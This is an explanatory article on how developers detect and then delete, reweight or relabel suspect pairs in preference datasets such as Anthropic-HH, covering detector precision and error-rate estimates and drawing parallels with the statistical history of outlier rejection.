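# Deleting, reweighting or relabelling flagged examples in preference datasets

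## What is a flagged preference example, and what can be done with it?

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. Developers use these datasets to teach a language model which answers people like better, usually after it has learned to write fluent text and follow instructions. Public datasets range from about nine thousand pairs to well over a hundred thousand, and some of their labels are wrong.

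Nobody can reread that many pairs by hand, so people who prepare the data often run an automatic detector over it. A flag marks a pair as probably wrong or harmful to training. Somebody then has to decide whether to leave the flagged pair alone, delete it, give it less weight in training, or change its label.

### From an annotator's choice to a language model

One example is a pair of responses from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, reprinted in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. One response recommends an app called Car2Go as the fastest way to get a jump-start, which would not unlock the car, and explains over several sentences what to click and where to send a text. The other suggests the emergency roadside assistance number for the make of car,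 then asks whether the user is locked out, which the user has already said. The annotator chose the Car2Go response.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how such labels were collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate responses at each turn, and picked one to continue with. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers also rated how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. A worker who mildly preferred Car2Go would therefore have left the same record as one who was certain of it.

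That record goes into the training of a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. What connects scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_w$ and $y_l$ be the labelled winner and loser. The margin is the winner's score minus the loser's, $m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, and the model gives the probability that an annotator prefers the winner as

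$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, and only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum over all pairs of the loss

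$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m).$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the roadside answer an invented score of 1.5 and the Car2Go answer an invented score of −0.5. The labelled winner is Car2Go, so the margin is −2, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 12%, and the loss is 2.13. If the annotator had chosen the roadside answer, the margin would be +2 and the loss 0.13. Training on the pair as recorded therefore pushes the Car2Go answer's score up and the roadside answer's score down.

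In the standard pipeline, summarised in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. No annotator looks at these new responses. If enough pairs like this one have trained the reward model to favour long, confident answers to the wrong problem, the language model will learn to produce them.

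Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each score with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the language model in training assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a scaling constant.

The annotator need not be a person. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers of the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models sampled four responses to each prompt, had another language model score them, and took the highest and lowest as winner and loser. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO data for the OLMo 3 models included 125,000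 pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged and another 125,000 that came from a fixed heuristic. The loss is the same in every case, but a wrong label means something different. No person stated a preference in these datasets, so a label can only be wrong about what some person would have said.

### What a flag is

Some detectors look for a negative margin, some have several reward models vote on the pair or ask a language model to judge it, and some estimate the pair's effect on training. Because detectors differ in this way, a flag can mean either that the label is probably wrong or that the pair harms the reward model. A pair harms the reward model if including it in the training data worsens some measure of performance, which can happen even when the label is correct.

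Min and colleagues flagged the car pair as harmful using influence scores, which estimate how much one training pair raises or lowers the loss on a target set, a small trusted set of other pairs. They call a pair "negatively-contributing" if it raises that loss. Their target set here held 2,629 pairs in which the winning response was both helpful and short, and the car pair was among the 100 most harmful of 15,000 training pairs. The flag therefore means only that the reward model would probably do better on pairs with short winners if the car pair counted for less. Someone has to read the pair to judge whether its label is also wrong. Min and colleagues present it as mislabelled because they consider the rejected answer more accurate or appropriate. Most people would probably agree, although the pointless question at the end of the roadside answer may have put the annotator off.

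Flag precision is the share of flagged pairs whose recorded label is wrong. It varies a good deal between detectors and datasets, and the choice between treatments depends largely on it.

### The four treatments

Nearly everything that one can do to a flagged pair fits into a single formula. Give the pair a weight $w$, which sets how strongly it counts, and a label $q$ between 0 and 1, which gives the probability that the recorded winner is the better response. Its loss becomes

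$$\ell(m; w, q) = -w\,\bigl[\,q \log \sigma(m) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)\,\bigr].$$

An untouched pair has $w = 1$ and $q = 1$, which gives the ordinary loss. The table shows each treatment applied to the car pair at the margin of −2. The values 0.3 and 0.2 are arbitrary.

| Treatment | What the dataset then holds | w | q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Car2Go wins | 1 | 1 | 2.13 |
| Delete | nothing | 0 | – | 0 |
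| Reweight | Car2Go wins, at 30% strength | 0.3 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Relabel: reverse | roadside assistance wins | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Relabel: soft label | Car2Go is better with probability 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Relabel: tie | neither wins | 1 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| Relabel: new human judgment | whatever the new annotator decides | 1 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.13, 1.13 or 2.13 |

The last column does not rank the treatments, because a treatment that lowers the loss on a pair makes the data agree better with the reward model, which may be wrong.

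A pair can be left unchanged without being trusted completely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early work on learning from human comparisons, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate however obvious the better option is. Conservative DPO similarly turns every hard label into a soft one according to an estimated error rate, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) explains. Both methods treat all pairs alike, so they need no flags, but they also cannot treat the car pair differently from the rest.

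Deletion removes the pair from the training data and can be used regardless of how the pair was flagged. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes data cleaning as two steps, identifying unreliable pairs and then treating them, and combines the same detectors with either removing the pairs or reversing their labels.

Reweighting falls between deleting an example and leaving it alone. The person preparing the data can set the weights by hand, or a procedure can learn them during training. "Weight" also has a second meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight, the probability that its label matches the true preference. A reliability weight of 1 means the label is trusted, ½ means it is uninformative and 0 means it is reversed. A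 weight of 0 in the table deletes the car pair, whereas a reliability weight of 0 makes roadside assistance the winner.

Relabelling keeps the pair but changes its label. The bluntest way is to reverse the label, while a soft label gives some weight to each direction. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) weighs three possibilities: the recorded label is right, it is backwards, or the pair has no clear direction. It gives each possibility its own loss and mixes the three losses in proportions that it recalculates from the margin during training.

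A tie can mean that the two responses are equally good, which is information, or just that nobody can say which is better. Christiano and colleagues recorded a label of ½ for each option when a person called the two equally good, and left the comparison out of the database when the person could not compare them. A label of ½ in the formula above has its lowest loss at a margin of 0, so it trains the reward model to score the two responses alike. The tie loss of Cho and colleagues is also lowest at 0. But in the method of Luo and colleagues, a pair with reliability ½ has the same loss at every margin, so it provides no training signal, which is close to deleting it.

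Collecting a new human judgment is the most expensive treatment in the table, and the only one that adds information about the pair from outside the dataset and the detector. Min and colleagues used this procedure to check their flags. Four annotators read each conversation with its two responses shuffled and the original label hidden, then chose the more helpful and honest response or declared a tie. Reading the car pair this way would presumably settle it in a minute, but doing the same for ten thousand pairs is difficult.

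### Two assumptions behind the choice

The choice between these treatments turns on two assumptions: that the flag is right, and that there is one correct preference to recover. A formal definition by Yeh and Li makes both visible. They suppose that a noisy dataset is a sample from a mixture,

$$\mathbb{P} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+ + \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-,$$

where α is the share of bad data. Pairs from $\mathbb{P}_+$ have a good prompt and a reliable label. Pairs from $\mathbb{P}_-$ have a poor prompt, poor responses, an unreliable label, or several of these at once. To clean the data is to remove or correct the pairs that came from $\mathbb{P}_-$, so that what remains is a sample from $\mathbb{P}_+$ alone.

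On this definition, a flag is a guess that a pair came from $\mathbb{P}_-$. Deletion only requires that guess to be right, but reversal repairs a pair only if the label is the sole thing wrong with it. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) examines pairs from Anthropic-HH and identifies six sources of unreliability. One is mislabelling. Annotators may also face a question of taste with too little context, apply different criteria, or set different thresholds for the same criterion. In other pairs, both responses are harmful, or both are wrong or irrelevant. In one example, a user asks about robbing a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses offer advice. A flag on that pair is correct, but reversing the label would still mark a response that helps with the robbery as the preferred one.

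The assumption of one correct preference is implicit in the definition of "reliable". The definition allows each pair one of two labels, and its example of an unreliable label is one that names a winner when the other response is better. It does not specify for whom. This hardly matters for the car pair, but Min and colleagues also reprint a flagged pair in which a user calls "God bless" a good sentiment. The chosen response agrees warmly and wishes the user continued blessings, while the rejected one is more detached and advises the user to do what feels comfortable. The pair was flagged because the target set in that case favoured responses without flattery. Suppose that six readers in ten prefer the detached answer and four honestly prefer the warm one. If "better" means better according to most readers, the labels of those four belong to $\mathbb{P}_-$, and cleaning the data means deleting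 or reversing them. If a label is instead reliable whenever it truthfully reports what its annotator preferred, both labels belong to $\mathbb{P}_+$, and a detector that looks for disagreement with the majority would flag reliable labels. The definition's own example fits the first reading better. Yeh and Li do acknowledge that preference data have no ground truth for checking labels, and that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

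The Bradley-Terry model does not resolve this. Under the model, when two responses' scores differ by 1, about 27% of annotators should choose the lower-scoring one, even if nothing is wrong with the data. But the model gives each response a single score, so it treats disagreement as random variation around a shared scale of quality, even if the same people dissent every time.

A soft label of 0.6 can mean either 60% confidence that the recorded winner is the better response or that 60% of annotators prefer it. Only the first meaning assumes that there is one correct preference. The loss is the same for both, but asking more annotators distinguishes them, because more answers should move a confidence estimate towards 0 or 1 and leave a real division of opinion near 0.6.

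## How often is a flag right?

Measuring how often a flag is right requires knowing which labels are wrong, and for most preference pairs nobody knows. Detectors instead compare the recorded label with other labels in the dataset, external reward models, a language model's label, or a target set. A flag therefore marks a disagreement. How often that disagreement means the label is wrong depends on both the detector and how common wrong labels are.

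### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is a reward model trained on the dataset itself, which flags every pair with a negative margin. A single model's margins depend partly on chance, for instance on the order in which it saw the data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, therefore trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, shuffling the data each time. Write $m_{i,k}$ for the margin that model $k$ gives pair $i$. The mean and spread of the ten margins are

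$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} m_{i,k}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(m_{i,k}-\hat\mu_i\right)^2}.$$

About a quarter of the training pairs had a mean margin below zero, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues checked the method by sorting a validation set by mean margin and asking GPT-4 to judge the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest means, 54% of those near zero, and 16% of the 500 lowest. If GPT-4 was right, about five in six of the lowest pairs had wrong labels, but a flag just below zero was right only about half the time. One reason is that the two responses can be nearly equivalent. In one pair with a mean of 0.0027, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine and both responses simply ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind, so neither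 label seems clearly wrong.

An ensemble of this kind is trained on the labels it is supposed to check. If most annotators favour long answers, all ten models will probably favour them too, and will flag the labels of annotators who did not. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead used eight outside reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Each model votes for the recorded label if it scores the labelled winner higher. On Anthropic-HH, 37.1% of labels received all eight votes, 37.2% received four to seven, 18.7% received one to three, and 7.1% received none. One of the labels with no votes concerns a user looking for a Christmas present for a dog. The labelled winner suggests asking the dog, while the loser recommends a bed and some toys. Outside models are less likely to repeat the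 dataset's errors, but they have preferences learned from their own training data, and the eight often disagreed with one another.

A language model can also judge a pair directly. Min and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three worked examples, then asked which of two responses was more helpful and honest. A pair is flagged if the model's choice contradicts the label. This method needs no training, but it gives only a single verdict per pair, so the user cannot adjust a threshold to get fewer, more reliable flags.

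Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed and the open-source library Cleanlab implements, works with any classifier. The user splits the data into parts and has the classifier predict the labels in each part after training only on the others. The threshold for each class is the average probability the classifier gives that class across the examples labelled with it. If an example is labelled "bad" but its predicted probability of being "good" exceeds the threshold for "good", the method counts the label as a probable error. Using separate thresholds partly corrects for a classifier that is consistently overconfident about one class. The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong overall.

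Influence scores start from a different question: how would the loss on a target set change if one training pair counted slightly more? Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on pair $i$ and $L_T$ the total loss on the target set. The gradient $\nabla$ of a loss points in the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that loss fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how that loss curves around the trained model. Raising the weight of pair $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ moves the trained parameters by roughly $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the target loss gives the resulting change in that loss, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence score:

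$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_T^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i .$$

A positive score means the pair raises the target loss, so the detector flags pairs whose score exceeds some threshold. Suppose a pair has a long winner, while the winners in the target set are short. A change that lowers the loss on the pair tends to raise the loss on the target set, so the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Their product is negative, and the minus sign in the score makes the score positive.

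The formula assumes a loss with a single smooth minimum, which neural networks do not have. It also describes a tiny change in an example's weight, whereas deletion changes the weight from 1 to 0. Computing it for a language model requires further approximations. The model that Min and colleagues used had 42 million trainable parameters, and $H$ has a row and a column for each. They approximated the inverse of $H$ and compressed every gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, and computing the scores afterwards took a minute and a half. With so many approximations, the scores need to be tested to establish whether they find wrong labels.

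### A test with planted errors

Min and colleagues ran such a test by planting errors in 15,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. To imitate annotators who favour length, they picked a fifth of the pairs and reversed the label wherever the shorter response had won, which changed 6.56% of all labels. In a separate dataset, they imitated annotators who favour sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. They had two language models rate each response, then reversed 4.17% of the labels so that the more sycophantic response won. Each target set contained pairs with the opposite preference. For length they used the short-winner set described earlier, and for sycophancy they used 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response won.

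They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unaltered pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Influence scores reached 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of the other methods scored pairs by the reward model's probability for the recorded label, which amounts to ranking them by one model's margin, and reached only 0.616 and 0.585.

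The language models acting as judges also did worse than influence scores. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores detected 5.3 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o and 25.6 points more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the differences were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Both judges date from 2024, and today's models would probably do better.

The target set matters as much as the formula. When Min and colleagues kept the planted length errors but switched to a target set whose winners were longer, the AUC fell to 0.202. This is far worse than guessing, because most unaltered pairs now ranked as more suspicious than the errors. With short winners from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.620. The size of the target set mattered less, and about 50 well-chosen pairs were enough to find the length errors. But Min and colleagues knew which bias they had planted and chose the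 target set to oppose it, whereas someone cleaning real data has to guess what the errors look like. In this test, a rule that flagged every pair with a longer winner would have caught all the length errors, along with more than half of the unaltered pairs.

A detector with an AUC of 0.8 can also raise many false alarms. To catch 80% of the planted length errors, the detector had to flag 34% of the unaltered pairs. In a dataset of 15,000 pairs, that means about 790 errors caught and 4,700 false alarms, a precision of 14%. For sycophancy, it flagged 51% of the unaltered pairs, and its precision was about 6%. These precision figures are somewhat too low, because some of the unaltered labels were presumably already wrong.

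### Why rare errors make for poor flags

Most of those false alarms arise because good pairs vastly outnumber bad ones. If a share $\pi$ of labels is wrong, and a detector catches a share $s$ of the wrong ones while flagging a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The share of flags that are right depends on how many labels are wrong, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of good pairs. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs where a fifth of the labels are wrong, it catches 1,600 of the 2,000 errors and flags 2,400 of the 8,000 good pairs, so 40% of its flags are right. If only a twentieth of the labels are wrong, the same detector catches 400 of the 500 errors and flags 2,850 of the 9,500 good pairs, so 12% of its flags are right. For half its flags to be right on the cleaner dataset,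 while still catching 80% of the errors, it would have to wrongly flag only about 4% of good pairs.

The usual remedy is to flag fewer pairs, since precision tends to be highest among the most suspicious ones. Min and colleagues checked this on real labels by computing influence scores on Anthropic-HH without planted errors. They then had the four annotators described earlier judge afresh the 100 pairs that the scores marked as most harmful.

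| Sample | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by the short-winner target set | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs from the same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most harmful by the less-sycophantic target set | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random pairs from the same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In the length experiment, wrong labels were between three and four times as common among the flagged pairs as in the random sample. But the new annotators agreed with the original labels on 38 of the 100 most suspicious pairs, and another 15 had no clear winner. Those 100 pairs were the top 0.7% of the data, and precision would probably be lower further down the ranking. Precision was a little higher for sycophancy, but a third of the random pairs also counted as mislabelled, so the flag was less of an improvement over random sampling.

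Two of the four new annotators also wrote the paper. They could not see the original labels, but they knew what the experiment was designed to find, and someone who considers verbosity a flaw may well prefer the shorter answer. "Mislabelled" means that the new annotators preferred the other response. Min and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences vary with what an annotator takes "helpful" to mean.

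### Why estimates of the error rate disagree

Precision depends heavily on the share of wrong labels, but estimates of that share for Anthropic-HH, or parts of it, range from 7% to 39%.

| Comparison with the recorded label | Share in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Cleanlab flags (Pan and colleagues) | 39% |
| Fewer than four of eight outside reward models agree (Yeh and colleagues) | 26% |
| Mean margin of ten models below zero (Wang and colleagues) | about 25% |
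| New annotators, two random samples (Min and colleagues) | 13% and 33% |
| None of eight outside reward models agrees (Yeh and colleagues) | 7% |

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, from running Cleanlab on five datasets. It lists 321,600 samples for Anthropic-HH, about twice the number of pairs, so the classifier apparently classified each response separately as good or bad. But a comparison only records which response was preferred. When both responses are poor, the preferred one is still labelled good, and a classifier that correctly rates it as poor will contradict that label.

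Their other results fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of SHP, which also consists of comparisons. It flagged only 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, for which Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual responses. A classifier that guessed at random would contradict about half the labels, so the 48% may reflect a weak classifier more than bad labels. The 39% for Anthropic-HH is therefore poor evidence that so many of its comparisons are mislabelled.

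*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives an older, often repeated estimate that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. The paper defines noise as disagreement with a reference, such as experts' preferences. Only one of the ten earlier estimates it lists concerns human annotators, who were crowd workers on the MT-Bench benchmark with a noise rate of 19–37%. The other nine concern labels from reward models or language models. The 28–31% listed for Anthropic-HH is the error rate of AI annotators, presumably measured against the human labels. A detector that uses a language model as judge would count the same disagreements as human errors.

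Even the rate at which two people disagree doesn't show how often either is wrong. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. If two people each err independently with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a disagreement rate of 37% means each errs about 25% of the time. But if they want different things from an answer, they may disagree that often without either making an error.

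The new human judgments collected by Min and colleagues are the most direct evidence on reversed labels, although they cover only 200 random pairs. They suggest that between a tenth and a third of the labels in the sampled parts of Anthropic-HH would change if other people judged the pairs. The datasets with ratings had low flag rates. If those datasets really are cleaner, a detector that works tolerably on Anthropic-HH will have much lower precision when reused on them.

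### What a single label can reveal

A better detector would help, but Luo and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any detector with one annotation per pair. Let $d$ be the true margin between two responses A and B, and suppose the detector knows it exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who reports faithfully picks A with probability $\sigma(d)$. If the label was reversed, A appears as the winner with probability $\sigma(-d)$. The detector must classify the one label as faithful or reversed, when both are equally likely beforehand.

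The best it can do is to call the label reversed whenever the truly weaker response appears as the winner. This goes wrong when a faithful annotator happened to pick the weaker response, as some annotators will. It also goes wrong when the annotator picked the weaker response and the reversal then made the label look right. Each mistake has probability $\sigma(-|d|)$, so the lowest possible error rate is

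$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

Assuming equal odds overstates how often a flag is right, since most labels are not reversed. The table therefore also gives this ideal test's flag precision when 20% or 5% of labels are reversed, calculated from the same two probabilities.

| True margin | Lowest possible error rate, equal odds | Flag precision, 20% reversed | Flag precision, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
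| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 65% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 93% | 74% |

At a margin of 0, the label gives no information about whether it was reversed, so flagging pairs is no better than picking them at random. At a margin of 2, a person would pick the better response almost nine times in ten, but if reversals are rare, most labels that contradict the margin are still cases where the person chose the weaker response. Luo and colleagues also show that finding every reversed label among $n$ pairs requires true margins of order $\log n$. For 15,000 pairs, $\log n$ is about 9.6, and at that margin a person would pick the weaker response about once in 15,000 tries.

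Real detectors have to estimate the margins as well. Luo and colleagues tested the detector from their reweighting method on simulated data in which labels were reversed only at margins of at least 3.5, and 91% of its flags were right. When they trained a language model on real comparisons with 10–30% of the labels reversed at random, 24–50% of the flags were right, and the detector caught only about 30% of the reversed labels.

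This limit applies when a pair has only one label. A second, independent annotation adds evidence that no analysis of the first can supply, which is a good reason to have people re-annotate the pairs the detector is unsure about.

### Flags on pairs that nobody mislabelled

So far a wrong label has meant a reversed one, but the six sources of unreliable feedback mentioned earlier cover much more than reversals. To find them, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 Anthropic-HH pairs from each of four groups, defined by how many of the eight reward models agreed with the label. Three annotators read each pair, judged whether the labelled winner was better, the loser was better, both were good or both were bad, and explained their answers.

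Yeh and colleagues then looked for causes in three sets of troublesome pairs: those where no reward model ranked the responses as labelled and most annotators also opposed the label, those where most annotators called both responses bad, and those where the annotators could not agree. The table gives the share of each set that they traced to each cause.

| Source | No model support | Both bad | No agreement |
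|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only mislabelled pairs have labels that are simply reversed. In one such pair, a user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks for other activities. The response labelled better suggests board games again, while the other suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together, so reversing the label fixes the pair.

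Mislabelling explains only 64% of the cases where eight reward models and most of the human readers disagreed with the label. The percentages in that column match 21 pairs out of 33. If that count is right, 21 of the 40 pairs sampled from the group without model support were clearly mislabelled, so the precision of a unanimous vote is slightly above one half. The sample is small, but the result is close to the 47 in 100 that Min and colleagues found using a quite different method.

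Reversing the label doesn't help when both responses are harmful, as in the earlier pair about robbing a neighbour's house, or when both are off-topic chat about television. The original annotators could not reject both, so they had to pick one, perhaps on a trivial detail.

The other sources of disagreement need not involve a mistake by anyone. When a prompt asks for trip ideas, one response suggests shopping and the other a zoo, and the better answer depends on who is travelling. Some annotators prefer a direct answer, while others prefer a clarifying question. Two annotators may agree that both responses give poor tips for keeping cool, yet only one of them thinks better wording is enough reason to pick a response. These differences account for 94% of the pairs on which the annotators could not agree, and mislabelling accounts for 2%. A new annotator could easily choose the other response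 in a pair where such differences exist without either person having made an error.

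## What did statisticians learn about discarding outliers?

An outlier is an observation that lies far from the others. Whoever analyses the data can keep it, drop it, move it closer to the rest or give it less weight. These options correspond closely to the treatments of a flagged preference pair. Astronomers and surveyors argued early on about how to handle suspicious data, and statisticians have studied the options for almost two centuries. Some of their findings apply directly to preference data, but others hold only when the observations are measurements.

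### The dispute over rejection

In 1838 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote that he had never rejected an observation merely because it had a large residual, the difference between an observation and the value fitted to the data. In their survey work, he and J. J. Baeyer counted every completed observation equally, because Bessel thought any other practice would make the results arbitrary. Anscombe (1960) quotes Bessel in *Rejection of Outliers* and adds that even writers who condemned rejection altogether tended to make an exception for obviously wrong readings.

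The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce proposed the first probability-based rule for discarding outliers in 1852. According to MathWorld, the analyst starts with a number of observations to reject, then compares how likely the full set of residuals is with how likely it is if those observations are treated as abnormal. If the resulting threshold rejects a different number, the analyst repeats the calculation with that number. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, objected to the rule in 1856, and the University of York's *American Contributions to Mathematical Statistics* lists a paper by J. Winlock about his objection. In 1863 William Chauvenet published a simpler rule, which rejects an observation if the probability of a deviation at least that large is below $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of observations.

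Suppose someone measures the same length seven times and gets 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2, 9.8, 10.0 and 14.0. The mean is 10.57, which is higher than six of the seven readings. The standard deviation of all seven is 1.52, so the last reading is 2.26 standard deviations above the mean. Chauvenet's limit for seven readings is 1.80, so his rule rejects it. In 1884 Wright recommended rejecting only readings more than 3.37 standard deviations from the mean, since this would discard about one good reading in a thousand.

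With the same standard deviation, Wright's rule keeps the 14.0. It would also keep a reading of 14,000, because a larger outlier increases both its own residual and the standard deviation. In a sample of seven, no reading can lie more than 2.27 sample standard deviations from the mean. But if the observer knows from earlier work that the instrument's standard deviation is 0.15, the 14.0 is 23 standard deviations from the mean and both rules reject it.

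### Rejection as insurance

Anscombe thought that the inventors of these rules had never explained what rejection was supposed to achieve, and nobody had justified the rates at which the rules rejected good readings. Even when every reading is good, Peirce's and Chauvenet's rules reject at least one from about half of all samples. Wright's rule rejects about one reading in a thousand, and later rules based on a 5% significance test reject about one reading in $20n$, where $n$ is the sample size.

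Anscombe compared a rejection rule to fire insurance. The premium is the precision lost when all the data are good, because the rule sometimes discards good readings. The protection is the reduction in error when some readings are bad. He measured the premium by the increase in the estimate's variance and worked out how much protection a 2% premium would give.

In a large sample with a known standard deviation σ, a rule that rejects residuals beyond 3.14σ discards 0.17% of good readings. It protects well against errors of about 5σ or more, but less well against smaller ones. In an experiment with four fitted parameters for every five readings, an error has to reach nearly 13σ before rejection protects well against it, because a flexible model partly fits the bad reading, which shrinks its residual. With only three readings and an unknown σ, the rule can reject one extreme only if it is more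 than 82 times as far from the median as the other extreme. Anscombe called this three-reading version "utterly useless and absurd".

Cleaning preference data can raise the variance of an estimate by far more than 2%. In the test with planted length errors described earlier, catching 80% of the errors with influence scores meant also flagging 34% of the unaltered pairs. Deleting a random third of the good pairs would raise the variance by about half. Deletion may still be worthwhile if the errors do enough damage, but someone reasoning like Anscombe's householder would assess that damage first.

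### Trimming, winsorizing and weighting

Statisticians can also limit the effect of the 14.0 in several ways without deciding that it is wrong. The table compares these methods with keeping or rejecting the value. The limit of 0.3 in the fifth row is arbitrary.

| Method | What happens to the 14.0 | Estimate | Counterpart for a flagged pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | counts in full | 10.57 | leave alone |
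| Rejection | goes | 10.00 | delete |
| Trimming, one reading at each end | goes, along with the 9.8 | 10.04 | delete |
| Winsorizing, one reading at each end | becomes 10.2 | 10.04 | relabel |
| M-estimation with a limit of 0.3 | keeps a weight of 0.08 | 10.05 | reweight |
| Median | counts only as "above the middle" | 10.00 | – |

Trimming removes a fixed number of readings from each end, however ordinary they look. Winsorizing replaces the extreme readings with the nearest remaining ones, so here the 9.8 also becomes 9.9. Like relabelling, it keeps the observation but changes its value.

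Winsorizing doesn't correct the 14.0, since nobody believes it was really a 10.2. Anscombe gives an example of a real correction in a field layout with nine plots. One yield is recorded as 13.9, and the others range from 4.9 to 6.4. Three of the nine residuals are equally large, so the residuals alone can't show which reading is wrong. But an experimenter who knows what yields to expect may guess that the first digit is a mistake and the yield should be 3.9.

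M-estimation limits how strongly each reading pulls on the estimate. The mean is the value $T$ at which the residuals $x_i - T$ sum to zero, so a reading 4 units away pulls forty times as hard as one 0.1 away. Peter Huber, whose 1964 work Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, describes as the first theoretical breakthrough in the field, capped the pull at a limit $k$:

$$\sum_i \psi(x_i - T) = 0, \qquad \psi(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r| \le k,\\ k\,\mathrm{sign}(r) & \text{if } |r| > k.\end{cases}$$

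With $k = 0.3$, the first six readings contribute $60 - 6T$ and the last contributes 0.3, so the contributions sum to zero when $T = 10.05$. A weighted mean gives the same answer if the first six readings have weight 1 and the last has weight $k/|r| = 0.3/3.95$, or about 0.08. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Robust Statistics: How Not to Reject Outliers* (1989) introduced chemists to the idea of keeping outliers at a lower weight.

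Hampel gave two ways to compare these methods. The influence curve shows how far a tiny amount of extra data at a given value would move the estimate. The curve rises without limit for the mean as the value moves away from the centre, levels off at the cap for Huber's estimator, and drops to zero at the cut-off for a rejection rule. The breakdown point is the share of bad readings at which an estimate becomes completely unreliable. It is zero for the mean, since a single reading can move the mean anywhere. It equals the share trimmed from each end for a trimmed mean, and one half for the median. If the last reading were 140, the mean would be 28.57 and every other estimate in the table would stay the same.

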